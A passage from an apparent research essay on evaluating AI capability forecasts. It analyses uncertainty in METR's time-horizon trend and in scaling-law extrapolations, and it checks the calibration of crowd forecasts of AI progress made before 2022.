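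Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found the same bias in tests of AI forecasters. One set of questions included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by the time of the test only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of that set had resolved early in this way. They propose using only questions for which the tester could already confirm every possible answer. For date forecasts, this means waiting until the upper limit has passed. A tester who can't wait can check the lower limits alone, by taking every forecast whose lower limit has passed and calculating the share of milestones that arrived before that limit. For correct 90% intervals, this share should be about 5%.

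Selective publication can bias a test even if every recorded outcome is accurate. AI companies choose which benchmark results to release and have little reason to publicise disappointing ones. Forecasters are also more likely to publicise a good record. Suppose ten people each publish 20 independent 90% intervals with a true coverage of only 75%. There is a 62% chance that at least one person will have two or fewer misses, and so appear to have at least 90% coverage. The tester needs all ten records, including those of people who stopped mentioning their forecasts.

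## Parameter uncertainty in METR's time-horizon trend

METR's time-horizon trend is probably one of the easier AI forecasts to test, because METR publishes the data and code behind it and has kept measuring new systems since it first drew the line in March 2025. Two things still complicate any test: the outcomes are themselves estimates with wide error bars, and METR has since revised both its tasks and its calculations.

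### From task attempts to a trend line

METR gives AI systems a suite of automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's human time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks had no usable timing, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

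Each AI attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve for the probability $p$ that the AI completes a task with human time $t$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the AI's time horizon. The other parameter, $\beta$, sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates a separate $h$ and $\beta$ for each AI. It then fits a least-squares line to the logarithm of $h$ against release date, and the slope of this line gives the doubling time.

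| Layer | What METR estimates | What the calculation treats as known |
|---|---|---|
| Human time of a task | An average of a few successful attempts, or an expert's value | The resulting time, from then on |
| Success of an AI | Its success rate on each task | The scoring of each attempt |
| Time horizon | $h$ and $\beta$ for each AI | The logistic shape of the curve |
| Trend | The slope and height of the line | The set of AIs, and that the trend is straight |

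To get an interval for the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues drew task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. They refitted the curves and the line, and repeated this 10,000 times. The interval of 166 to 240 days and the shaded band on their graph both come from this resampling. The band is therefore a confidence interval for the line, not a forecast interval for the next system. It shows where the line might have been if METR had given the same AIs a different set of similar tasks.

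*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a preprint on the software industry, instead resampled the AIs 10,000 times and kept METR's tasks fixed. The resulting band reflects the uncertainty from which systems happened to be released, but not from which tasks METR happened to choose. It also isn't a forecast interval for the next system.

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a time horizon of one month of work (167 hours) and got a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They said the interval left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which were "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". METR therefore agreed with Chatfield from the start that uncertainty about the model matters more than uncertainty about its parameters.

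### Why the slope is more certain than the points

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He was much more confident about the slope of the trend, because the errors in different AIs' estimated time horizons are correlated. If the task suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every AI's estimate is too high, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper.

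METR needs more tasks to make its estimates more precise. Extra attempts at the same tasks don't help much, because a second attempt mostly repeats the result of the first. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, an AI would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure is 83%.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and guessed the times for the rest. Kwa's note credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that errors in these guesses could distort the slope. If the guesses are all too high or all too low, they affect the results for recent AIs much more than for older ones, so METR could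 misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

### What an uncertain slope does to a forecast

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 reanalysis by Jonas Moss, used a single Bayesian model to estimate abilities, task difficulties and the trend. With a straight trend, the estimated doubling time was about 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The reanalysis used only the revised suite, so its data left out the years before 2023, when progress was slowest.

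Over 24 months, the two ends of this seemingly tight interval lead to time horizons that differ by a factor of more than three. A doubling time of 5.1 months multiplies the time horizon by 26, one of 4.3 months by 48, and one of 3.7 months by 90.

A forecast for a particular system also has to account for the scatter of systems around the trend line. Suppose this scatter has a standard deviation of half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4, and the forecaster knows the line's current value exactly.

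| Lead time | Growth, allowing for the slope only | Growth, allowing for slope and scatter | Share of variance from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3.4 to 5.4 times | 2.1 to 8.7 times | 10% |
| 24 months | 26 to 90 times | 19 to 120 times | 45% |
| 48 months | 680 to 8,000 times | 560 to 9,400 times | 77% |

A forecaster could ignore the error in the slope for the next few releases with little effect on the forecast interval. At four years, that error accounts for most of the interval's width. These conclusions assume that the trend stays straight and that Moss's interval for the slope is wide enough, but Moss says it is too narrow.

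### Human times that nobody knows exactly

Moss's reason is that the model, like METR's, treats human times as known. The public data include only an average for each task, not the individual times, and Moss thought the omission "could be a big deal".

METR's measurements of task length are very noisy. In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their labels, because the largest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. This inflates the time horizons of the strongest AIs.

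Barry tried to measure the effect of noise in the human times by adding more of it, seeing how the time horizons responded, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method extrapolates beyond the data, and he couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to 50% time horizons.

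ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the doubling time. The intervals for individual time horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Moss's estimate of 4.3 months would therefore shift by at most about 0.4 months, which is within Moss's existing interval. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would also have little effect on the trend's slope.

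So the omission Moss worried about seems to matter much more for the individual points than for the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one exception. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong.

### The shape of the success curve

A forecaster who accepts the human times still has to choose a curve relating task length to the probability of success. The logistic curve gives an AI a very high probability of success on very short tasks, but real systems occasionally fail at them. One such failure is so improbable under a steep curve that it makes the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve can cross 50% at a longer task.

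Better results can perversely lower a model's estimated time horizon. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent time-horizon estimates by up to 35%.

A mistaken penalty term in METR's code had also made the curves too shallow. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered the time horizons of recent AIs by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier AIs. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7, mostly because of five long research-engineering tasks. Barry thought these choices mattered less than which tasks were in the suite, and most of the alternatives stayed within METR's intervals. But METR's intervals for Opus 4.6 are so wide that an estimate could change a lot and still fall inside them.

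Barry compared the curves by how well they predicted task families left out of the fit. The best one used a single value of $\beta$ for all AIs. Separate values should describe each AI better, but the error from estimating them, which is parameter uncertainty in the narrow sense, outweighed that gain.

Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared value but dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AIs rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Instead, they fitted a smooth curve to data from 26 AIs. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An AI that can do 2-minute tasks can therefore do many 30-minute ones, and difficulty increases much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

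This curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from AIs of the GPT-4 era, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. METR's intervals don't account for this kind of error because METR fits the same logistic curve to every resampled data set.

Because of the flat stretch, some of the fast growth in 2024 may have needed only a modest improvement in ability. The flat stretch doesn't explain later growth, since the best systems had time horizons above 30 minutes by early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's underlying ability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks could bring another flat or steep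 stretch, which no amount of data on shorter tasks would reveal.

### A straight trend or a bending one

The last source of uncertainty is the assumption that the trend is straight. Moss found four growth curves that fit about equally well. The straight one reached a one-month time horizon in September 2028, with a 95% interval from March 2028 to May 2029. An accelerating one reached it in November 2027, before that interval begins.

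A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would favour a straight line or one that bends only slightly upwards. Moss refitted the models to all the data and got much the same results. The data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

The kink appears in METR's own figures. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days (interval 162 to 223). On the revised suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (interval 107 to 161), and the two intervals don't overlap. Part of the gap comes from the change of tasks, since the original suite gives 165 days since 2023, but the choice of starting year matters at least as much. Neither interval includes uncertainty about which starting year to use.

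### The March 2025 trend against later systems

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon METR had measured, 59 minutes. METR's headline trend, a doubling every seven months, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 2.4 hours nine months after that model's release. Claude Opus 4.5 came out at about that time, and METR measured its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, twice the forecast.

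The 95% interval for that measurement runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so it includes the forecast. Growth from 59 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes in nine months means a doubling time of 3.9 months. The doubling time would be about 10 months, slower than the trend, if the true figure were at the lower limit, and about 2 months if it were at the upper limit. A single measurement this uncertain can't show whether progress had sped up.

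The table repeats the calculation for other systems, in minutes. The date used for Claude Mythos Preview is March 2026, when METR evaluated an early version; METR published the result in May. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for Mythos come from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| System | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast | Measured on the original suite (95% interval) | Measured on the revised suite (95% interval) |
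|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.7 | 70 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 101 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 144 | 289 (109–1,225) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 184 | – | about 720 (318–3,960) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13 | 214 | – | at least 960 (510–3,300) |

All three measurements on the original suite are compatible with the forecast, but none of the five on the revised suite is, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate rose only from 56 minutes to 60 in METR's comparison. METR also calculated the first three revised figures before it corrected the penalty term. If that correction lowered their intervals by the full 20%, all three would include the forecast. Whether the forecast held for 2025 therefore depends on details of METR's method that are unrelated to how fast AI improved.

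The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos are harder to explain away. METR measured Mythos's time horizon at 16 hours or more. The forecast was 3.6 hours, and even the lower limit of the measurement, 8.5 hours, is more than twice that. If METR's guesses for the longest tasks were double the true values, the time horizon would fall by roughly half, to about 8 hours, and growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still have been faster than the trend. For Opus 4.6, Barry's two largest reductions, removing public tasks and adjusting for noise, together lower the time horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. That is 1.7 times the forecast, a gap that ordinary scatter could produce.

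These misses are weaker evidence than five independent misses would be, because the forecasts all start from the same system and use the same growth rate, and the measurements share most of their tasks.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take people about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The seven-month doubling trend would have reached only about 8 hours by November 2026.

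Cotra, who works at METR, had used the same trend in January 2026 to forecast the time horizon at the end of the year. She thought the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but raised her median to 24 in case growth had sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By March she considered this forecast much too low and guessed over 100 hours. If a working week means 40 hours, the November figure equals her 80th percentile from January and is well below her March guess, though it is for different tasks and came a few weeks before the end of the year.

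### Would a proper forecast interval have helped?

The comparison has so far used METR's measurement intervals because METR published no forecast interval for the next system. To reconstruct one roughly, we can assume again that systems scatter around the line by half a doubling, and also that the line passed through 59 minutes in February 2025.

Calculated from the release dates of the 12 frontier systems from 2019 to early 2025, $h$, the error term in the straight-line formula, is about 0.25 for March 2026. If the trend is straight, a "95%" plug-in interval from a line fitted to those systems has a coverage of about 89% for that date and about 81% for mid-2029, METR's central date for a one-month time horizon.

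For Opus 4.5, forecast nine months ahead, the plug-in interval runs from 73 to 284 minutes and the corrected one from 62 to 337. The original measurement of 289 minutes and the revised figure of 320 are both above the plug-in interval but inside the corrected one.

Accounting for parameter uncertainty would not have corrected the forecast for Mythos unless the forecaster had also chosen a different trend. Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that growth might have sped up. The newest system in their data, o3, was significantly above the long-run trend, and a fit to systems from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. They put little weight on this recent trend because it was based on only seven frontier systems. The table compares the two trends at the date of METR's Mythos evaluation.

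| Line fitted to | Central forecast | Plug-in 95% interval | With parameter uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 systems since 2019, doubling in 7 months | 3.6 hours | 1.8 to 7.0 hours | 1.5 to 8.4 hours |
| 7 systems since 2024, doubling in 143 days | 6.7 hours | 3.4 to 13 hours | 1.1 to 39 hours |

Only the last interval contains METR's estimate of 16 hours. Seven systems released within a year are weak evidence of where the line will be a year later, and the plug-in interval's coverage would be about 63% even if the recent trend were exactly straight. The scatter around the shorter line may be smaller than half a doubling. If it were half that, the upper limit would fall to about 16 hours.

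The choice of how much data to fit involves a tradeoff between parameter uncertainty and model error. The long record gives a precise estimate of the slope but includes a period of slower growth. The short, recent record gives a slope closer to the growth that followed, but an interval so wide that many readers would have found it useless. To get a narrow interval from the recent slope, a forecaster would have had to ignore the uncertainty in that slope.

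There is some independent evidence that the growth rate changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of capability. The speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on them. METR's tasks are of the same kind.

### How to run a full hindcast

Five systems compared with one starting point make a weak test. A better one would repeat the forecast from many past dates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, links to the analysis code and the raw data. A tester could proceed as follows:

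1. Pick the forecast dates by rule, such as the first day of every quarter from 2024, and fix the lead times at, say, 6 and 12 months.
2. At each date, keep only the AIs released by then, and decide which were at the frontier without looking at later ones.
3. Resample task families, tasks and attempts, using the same draw for every AI, and refit the curves and the line.
4. For each draw, simulate a new system by adding scatter to the extended line, with the t correction for a short record.
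5. Compute the plug-in interval from the same data.
6. Compare both intervals with the measured time horizon of the next frontier system after each lead time.
7. Repeat everything with lines that start in 2019 and in 2023, and with a random walk.

The shared draw in the third step matters because METR's current code resamples separately for each AI. Separate resampling is fine for error bars on single points, but it discards the correlation that makes the slope more certain. The last step should include a random walk because a random-walk forecaster would start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own 59-minute time horizon rather than from the trend line.

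The whole hindcast should use a single version of the task suite, since a change of tasks partway through could look like a change in growth. The revised suite has no results for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so any trend line starting in 2019 has to use their results from the original suite. According to Kwa's note, METR mostly writes tasks that AIs can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. The suite therefore reflects what people knew in 2024 and later, so a hindcast from early 2024 uses tasks that a forecaster at that date would not have had.

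*The Customer Is the Builder* includes a small hindcast, which fits the trend to earlier AIs and compares it with later ones. It follows METR's rule of leaving out any AI with a measured time horizon above 16 hours. That is reasonable when fitting a line, but in a coverage test it removes the outcomes most likely to lie above the forecast interval. It would be better to record such an AI as "above 16 hours" and count a miss whenever the whole interval is below that. METR also skips some releases, and had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 on the page where it added Mythos.

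Finally, such a hindcast would have few independent outcomes. METR's revised suite had 11 record-setting systems when it came out, and fitting a line before the first forecast would use several of them. Quarterly forecasts a year ahead also overlap, so one change in the growth rate would produce several misses in a row. The hindcast could show how much wider the corrected intervals are and how many misses they would have prevented, but it could not establish the coverage of either method.

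## Parameter uncertainty in scaling-law predictions

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the compute used to train it (the number of arithmetic operations). Loss measures how badly the model predicts data it hasn't seen. Developers fit the curve to small, cheap training runs and use it to plan expensive ones. Researchers who fit scaling laws can produce hundreds of data points because they train the models themselves, whereas METR has to wait for companies to release new systems.

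The simplest version, for compute $C$, is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The floor $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The amplitude $A$ sets the size of the loss that compute can remove, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly that removable loss shrinks as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.15, ten times as much compute cuts the removable loss by 29%.

### Two curves through the same runs

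Small runs have losses far above the floor, so they provide little information about its value. For these runs, a high floor with a large exponent gives almost the same losses as a low floor with a small exponent. In this hypothetical example, compute is in multiples of the smallest run, and the developer has trained only the first four models.

| Compute | Loss if $L = 1.70 + 2.30\,C^{-0.12}$ | Loss if $L = 2.01 + 2.00\,C^{-0.15}$ |
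|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 4.010 |
| 10 | 3.445 | 3.426 |
| 100 | 3.024 | 3.012 |
| 1,000 | 2.704 | 2.720 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.462 | 2.512 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.138 | 2.262 |

The curves are never more than 0.6% apart on the four runs, so if individual losses vary by half a percent, the developer can't tell which curve is right. At a thousand times the compute of the largest run, the forecast losses differ by 5.8%. The first curve reaches a loss of 2.262 with about an eighth of the compute the second needs, and only the first ever reaches 2.00.

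Knowing the floor would help, but the effect of an error in the exponent would still grow with distance from the data. An error of 0.02 changes the forecast of the removable loss by 15% at three orders of magnitude of compute from the middle of the data, and by 32% at six. This is the same pivoting as in the straight-line example, with the logarithm of compute in place of time. Unlike in a growth trend, the gap between two loss forecasts eventually levels off, approaching the difference between their floors, which is 0.31 here.

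*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared several scaling laws, each fitted to a separate sample of 128 runs. The models had 4 to 34 million parameters (here, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. This affected a comparison between two ways of arranging a network's layers. The second design appeared to overtake the first beyond the sizes tested when each had its own floor, but the first stayed ahead when they shared one.

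A scaling law can predict well near the data even if its parameters are uncertain. *M3* (2026) fits a law to 20 runs of models of financial-market data. The 90% confidence intervals are 0.28 to 0.49 for the model-size exponent and 5.07 to 5.53 for the floor. Yet when the researchers left out each model size in turn and refitted the law, the average error on the missing runs was only 0.66%. Only one of these five tests extrapolated to a larger model, which was about 3.5 times the size of the next largest.

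### Separating model size from data

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of language models, known as Chinchilla. It has separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ (a token is a word or part of a word):

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Developers often train every small model on the same number of tokens per parameter, such as 20. The model-size and data terms of the scaling law then fall together, so developers can't estimate their separate contributions from these runs. If both exponents are 0.3, for example, a fit that assigns all the removable loss to model size would match the runs as well as one that assigns it all to data. The two fits would also make the same prediction for a larger model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. But if the developer raised the ratio to 200 without changing the model's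 size, the first fit would predict no improvement and the second would predict that the removable loss would halve.

The exponents in the Chinchilla study were close, at 0.34 and 0.28. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved that when the exponents get closer at a single tokens-per-parameter ratio, the confidence interval for $A$ widens at least in inverse proportion to the gap between them. This bound is too weak to guarantee any widening at Chinchilla's gap of 0.06, but in their calculations the interval grew much faster than the bound.

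Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. Designs with freer variation in model size and data predicted held-out losses better than a design with 12 fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed the researchers' test for separating the two terms, most by less than a factor of four. The researchers take this to mean that the split between the terms is uncertain, not that the whole fit is useless.

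### Four ways to report the uncertainty

| Method | Error in the fit | Scatter of a new run | Wrong form of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | yes, approximately | no | no |
| Bootstrap refits | yes | no | no |
| Range of nearly optimal fits | partly | no | no |
| Conformal band | yes | yes | if past errors reveal it |

Error propagation is the cheapest. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used it for models that match images with text. Fitting the curve gives a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain each parameter is and how the errors move together. If $J$ lists how much the prediction changes when each parameter changes slightly, the variance of the prediction is

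$$\sigma^2=J^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta)\,J,$$

and the interval is the prediction plus or minus $t\sigma$. This treats the prediction as linear in the parameters. That is a doubtful approximation when very different floors and exponents fit about equally well.

A bootstrap resamples the runs or their residuals, refits the curve each time, and takes percentiles of the results. This works only if the refits converge. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the Chinchilla data from the published graphs, refitted the law, and judged the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), the software had stopped optimising too early during the bootstrap. Refits that stop early can stay close to their starting values, which makes the parameters look more certain than they are.

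Mlodozeniec and Frei's method finds the range of predictions from all curves that fit almost as well as the best one. They divide the possible parameter values into boxes and calculate the smallest fitting error that any curve in each box could have. They then discard the boxes that can't contain a good enough fit and split the others into smaller boxes.

In an example with ten simulated runs, designed to be ambiguous, two curves had fitting errors within 0.12% of each other. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Among all curves within 1% of the best fit, the predicted loss ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

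Even that range excludes the true loss. The simulated runs came from a curve with no floor, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through the data. Extending that curve gives a loss of about 0.045, well under half the lowest prediction. The fitted law has only one exponent, so it matches the slowdown with a nearby floor instead.

Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four real sets of 81 to 149 runs. They fitted the Chinchilla law the standard way, from a grid of 3,125 starting points, then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest run's compute, the most extreme curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Poor optimisation caused some of this spread, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum.

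Such a range has no nominal level against which to check its coverage. A 1% tolerance is also strict. In an ordinary least-squares fit of three parameters to ten runs, a 95% confidence interval for a single predicted value includes values from curves with up to about 80% more squared error than the best fit.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, recommend conformal prediction, which sets the width of a forecast interval from past forecast errors. They sort the runs by compute, fit the law to the 40% that used the least, and record its errors on the rest. They repeat this with the lowest 45%, 50%, and so on up to 85%. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors, adjusted slightly for the number of errors, give a 90% interval. This procedure predicts the runs with the most compute up to ten times each, so a large number of errors may come from only a few runs.

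### What a bootstrap of the fit leaves out

Bryant and Liu warn against building a forecast interval from bootstrap refits alone. The refits show how much the fitted curve might move, but a new run will also deviate from the curve. With enough runs in the fit, the bootstrap interval shrinks almost to nothing, while new runs still scatter around the curve as much as before.

A plug-in interval has the opposite fault, because it includes the scatter but ignores uncertainty in the fit. Which fault is worse depends on whether the fit or the scatter has the larger variance. The values in the table hold if the errors are normal, the variances are known and the curve has the right form.

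| Variance of the fit, relative to the scatter | "95%" plug-in interval | "95%" bootstrap of the fit alone | Interval with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 92% | 62% | 95% |
| Equal | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Four times | 62% | 92% | 95% |

Bootstrap intervals have lower coverage than plug-in intervals close to the data, but higher coverage far from it. A simple way to include both parameter uncertainty and scatter is to add a randomly chosen residual to the prediction from each refit. The residuals also contain any misfit of the curve, which can't be separated from scatter with only one run per configuration. *M3* cites its single run per configuration as a reason why its bootstrap doesn't capture the randomness of training. Repeating a few configurations with different random seeds would measure that randomness.

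Resampling can't correct an error that all the small runs share. If the small models are badly tuned, their losses are too high in every bootstrap sample. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 configurations at each scale, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

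### Predictions against larger runs

Nezhurina and colleagues published intervals alongside results from larger runs that they had left out of the fit. Their law predicts the error rate on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, which they report as accuracy. They fitted curves with and without a floor, first to runs up to a compute limit and then to runs up to twice that limit. The counts below compare their 95% intervals with the measured accuracies.

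| Curve | Runs in the fit | Inside | Exactly on a limit | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a floor | fewer | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| With a floor | more | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Without a floor | fewer | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Without a floor | more | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Leaving out the floor amounts to treating it as known to be zero, which made the intervals narrower and the predictions worse. The largest model's measured accuracy was 79.4%. The first fit without a floor predicted 82.5%, with an interval of 82.2% to 82.8%. The fit with an estimated floor predicted 79.7%, with an interval of 78.7% to 80.7%.

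Results still fell outside the intervals with a floor too often, though by at most 0.6 percentage points. These intervals allow only for error in the curve, and adding scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points would have brought all six results from the first fit inside. But every result that fell outside was above its interval, which suggests that the curves were also slightly too low. There are few results, and those from the same fit aren't independent.

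Two other methods, which both allow for the scatter of individual results, came closer to their nominal coverage. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts benchmark accuracy with a neural network instead of a power law, and 77.6% of outcomes fell inside its 80% intervals, compared with 74.6% for a variant of the network. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the observed benchmark scores, even though most of the intervals were narrow.

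Tests of loss predictions more often report the size of errors than the coverage of intervals. *Skaling* (2026) fits several laws to low-compute runs and predicts 112 high-compute ones. The average error was 0.6% for its new formula and about 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. Bryant and Liu found a similar gap when they held out the tenth of the original Chinchilla runs that used the most compute. Typical errors were 0.8% with their formula (0.5% to 1.2% across bootstrap refits) and 2.3% with the Chinchilla formula (1.6% to 2.7%). The ranges don't overlap, so parameter uncertainty doesn't explain the gap. Chatfield's point about the choice of model applies here even with a hundred or more runs.

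### From loss to capabilities

A forecaster can't infer what a model will be able to do from an interval for its loss alone, even if the interval has the right coverage. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On some tasks performance jumps suddenly, and on others it gets worse with scale or falls before it rises.

A forecaster can fit a second curve that converts loss into a benchmark score, but small differences in loss may become large differences in score. Suppose that the score rises by three percentage points whenever loss falls by 0.01. The two loss forecasts at a million units of compute, 2.138 and 2.262, would then convert to scores 37 points apart. The second curve's parameters are also estimates, and models with the same loss may still score above or below the curve.

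Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that the relationship between loss and capability holds across changes in model size, architecture and hyperparameters if the training data stay the same, but they warn that it fails when the data change. Bryant and Liu likewise treat each fitted law as specific to one type of model, one data distribution and one training method. Someone forecasting the AI systems of 2028 can't assume these will stay the same, and also has to forecast how much compute developers will use.

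## How crowd and contest forecasts of AI progress made before 2022 fared

Four collections of judgmental forecasts from before 2022 now have enough known outcomes to check.

| Forecasts | Forecasters | Level tested | Resolved | Result | Chance of a result this bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric AI questions on Metaculus, to July 2021 | Users of the site | 50% | 16 | 2 inside | 0.2% |
| Metaculus AI tournament, commissioned in 2019 | Users competing for prizes | Whole distribution | 69 of 111 | No overall bias, but opposite biases by topic | – |
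| Hypermind contest of 2021, first year | 60 to 70 forecasters competing for prizes | 90% | 4 | 2 inside | 5% |
| AI Impacts survey of 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | Yes-or-no probabilities | 32 | 10 reached, about 9 expected | – |

The last column is a binomial probability. It assumes independent outcomes, so the true chances are probably higher.

### Numeric questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people post forecasts, which it combines into one forecast per question. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The reviewer used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, because the answer is often obvious near the end.

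Sixteen of the 64 questions had numerical answers. Only two of the outcomes fell between the community's 25th and 75th percentiles, compared with an expected eight. If the outcomes are independent, correct intervals would contain two or fewer of them 0.2% of the time. That probability rises to 4% with a correlation of 0.1 and 18% with a correlation of one third, under the beta distribution from the earlier example of correlated misses. Moderate dependence could therefore explain the result, but outcomes on quite different subjects would have to be correlated.

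Progress was faster than the central forecast in eight of the 16 cases and slower in the other eight, which suggests that the intervals were too narrow rather than off-centre. If the forecast distributions were normal and correctly centred, coverage of 2 in 16 would mean that outcomes were spread about four times as widely as the forecasters expected. The exact 95% confidence interval for the coverage runs from 2% to 38%, and even at 38% the spread would be about a third wider than they expected.

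The two outcomes that fell inside their forecast ranges were both counts of research papers, which usually follow a steady trend. Other questions depended on things that could not be predicted from trends in AI. One asked how many machines would exceed a certain speed on a supercomputing benchmark, so the answer depended partly on whether people kept using that benchmark. Demand from bitcoin miners raised the price of graphics chips and put another outcome far outside the forecast range.

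The review also covered 41 questions about when events would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast, but this sample was skewed because events that happen early resolve first. The reviewer therefore also checked the five events that the community had given at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the review. Two had happened. Calibrated forecasts would do that badly at most 10% of the time. However, commenters argued that a third event should have counted, and three out of five would be unremarkable.

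### The Metaculus tournament

The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament in 2019. The tournament's 111 questions had lead times from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto analysed the site's own combined forecast at the time each question closed. This forecast gives more weight to people with good records.

He calculated the probability integral transform of each outcome, with high values meaning faster progress than forecast. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected distributions, showed no significant departure from a flat distribution for all the questions together.

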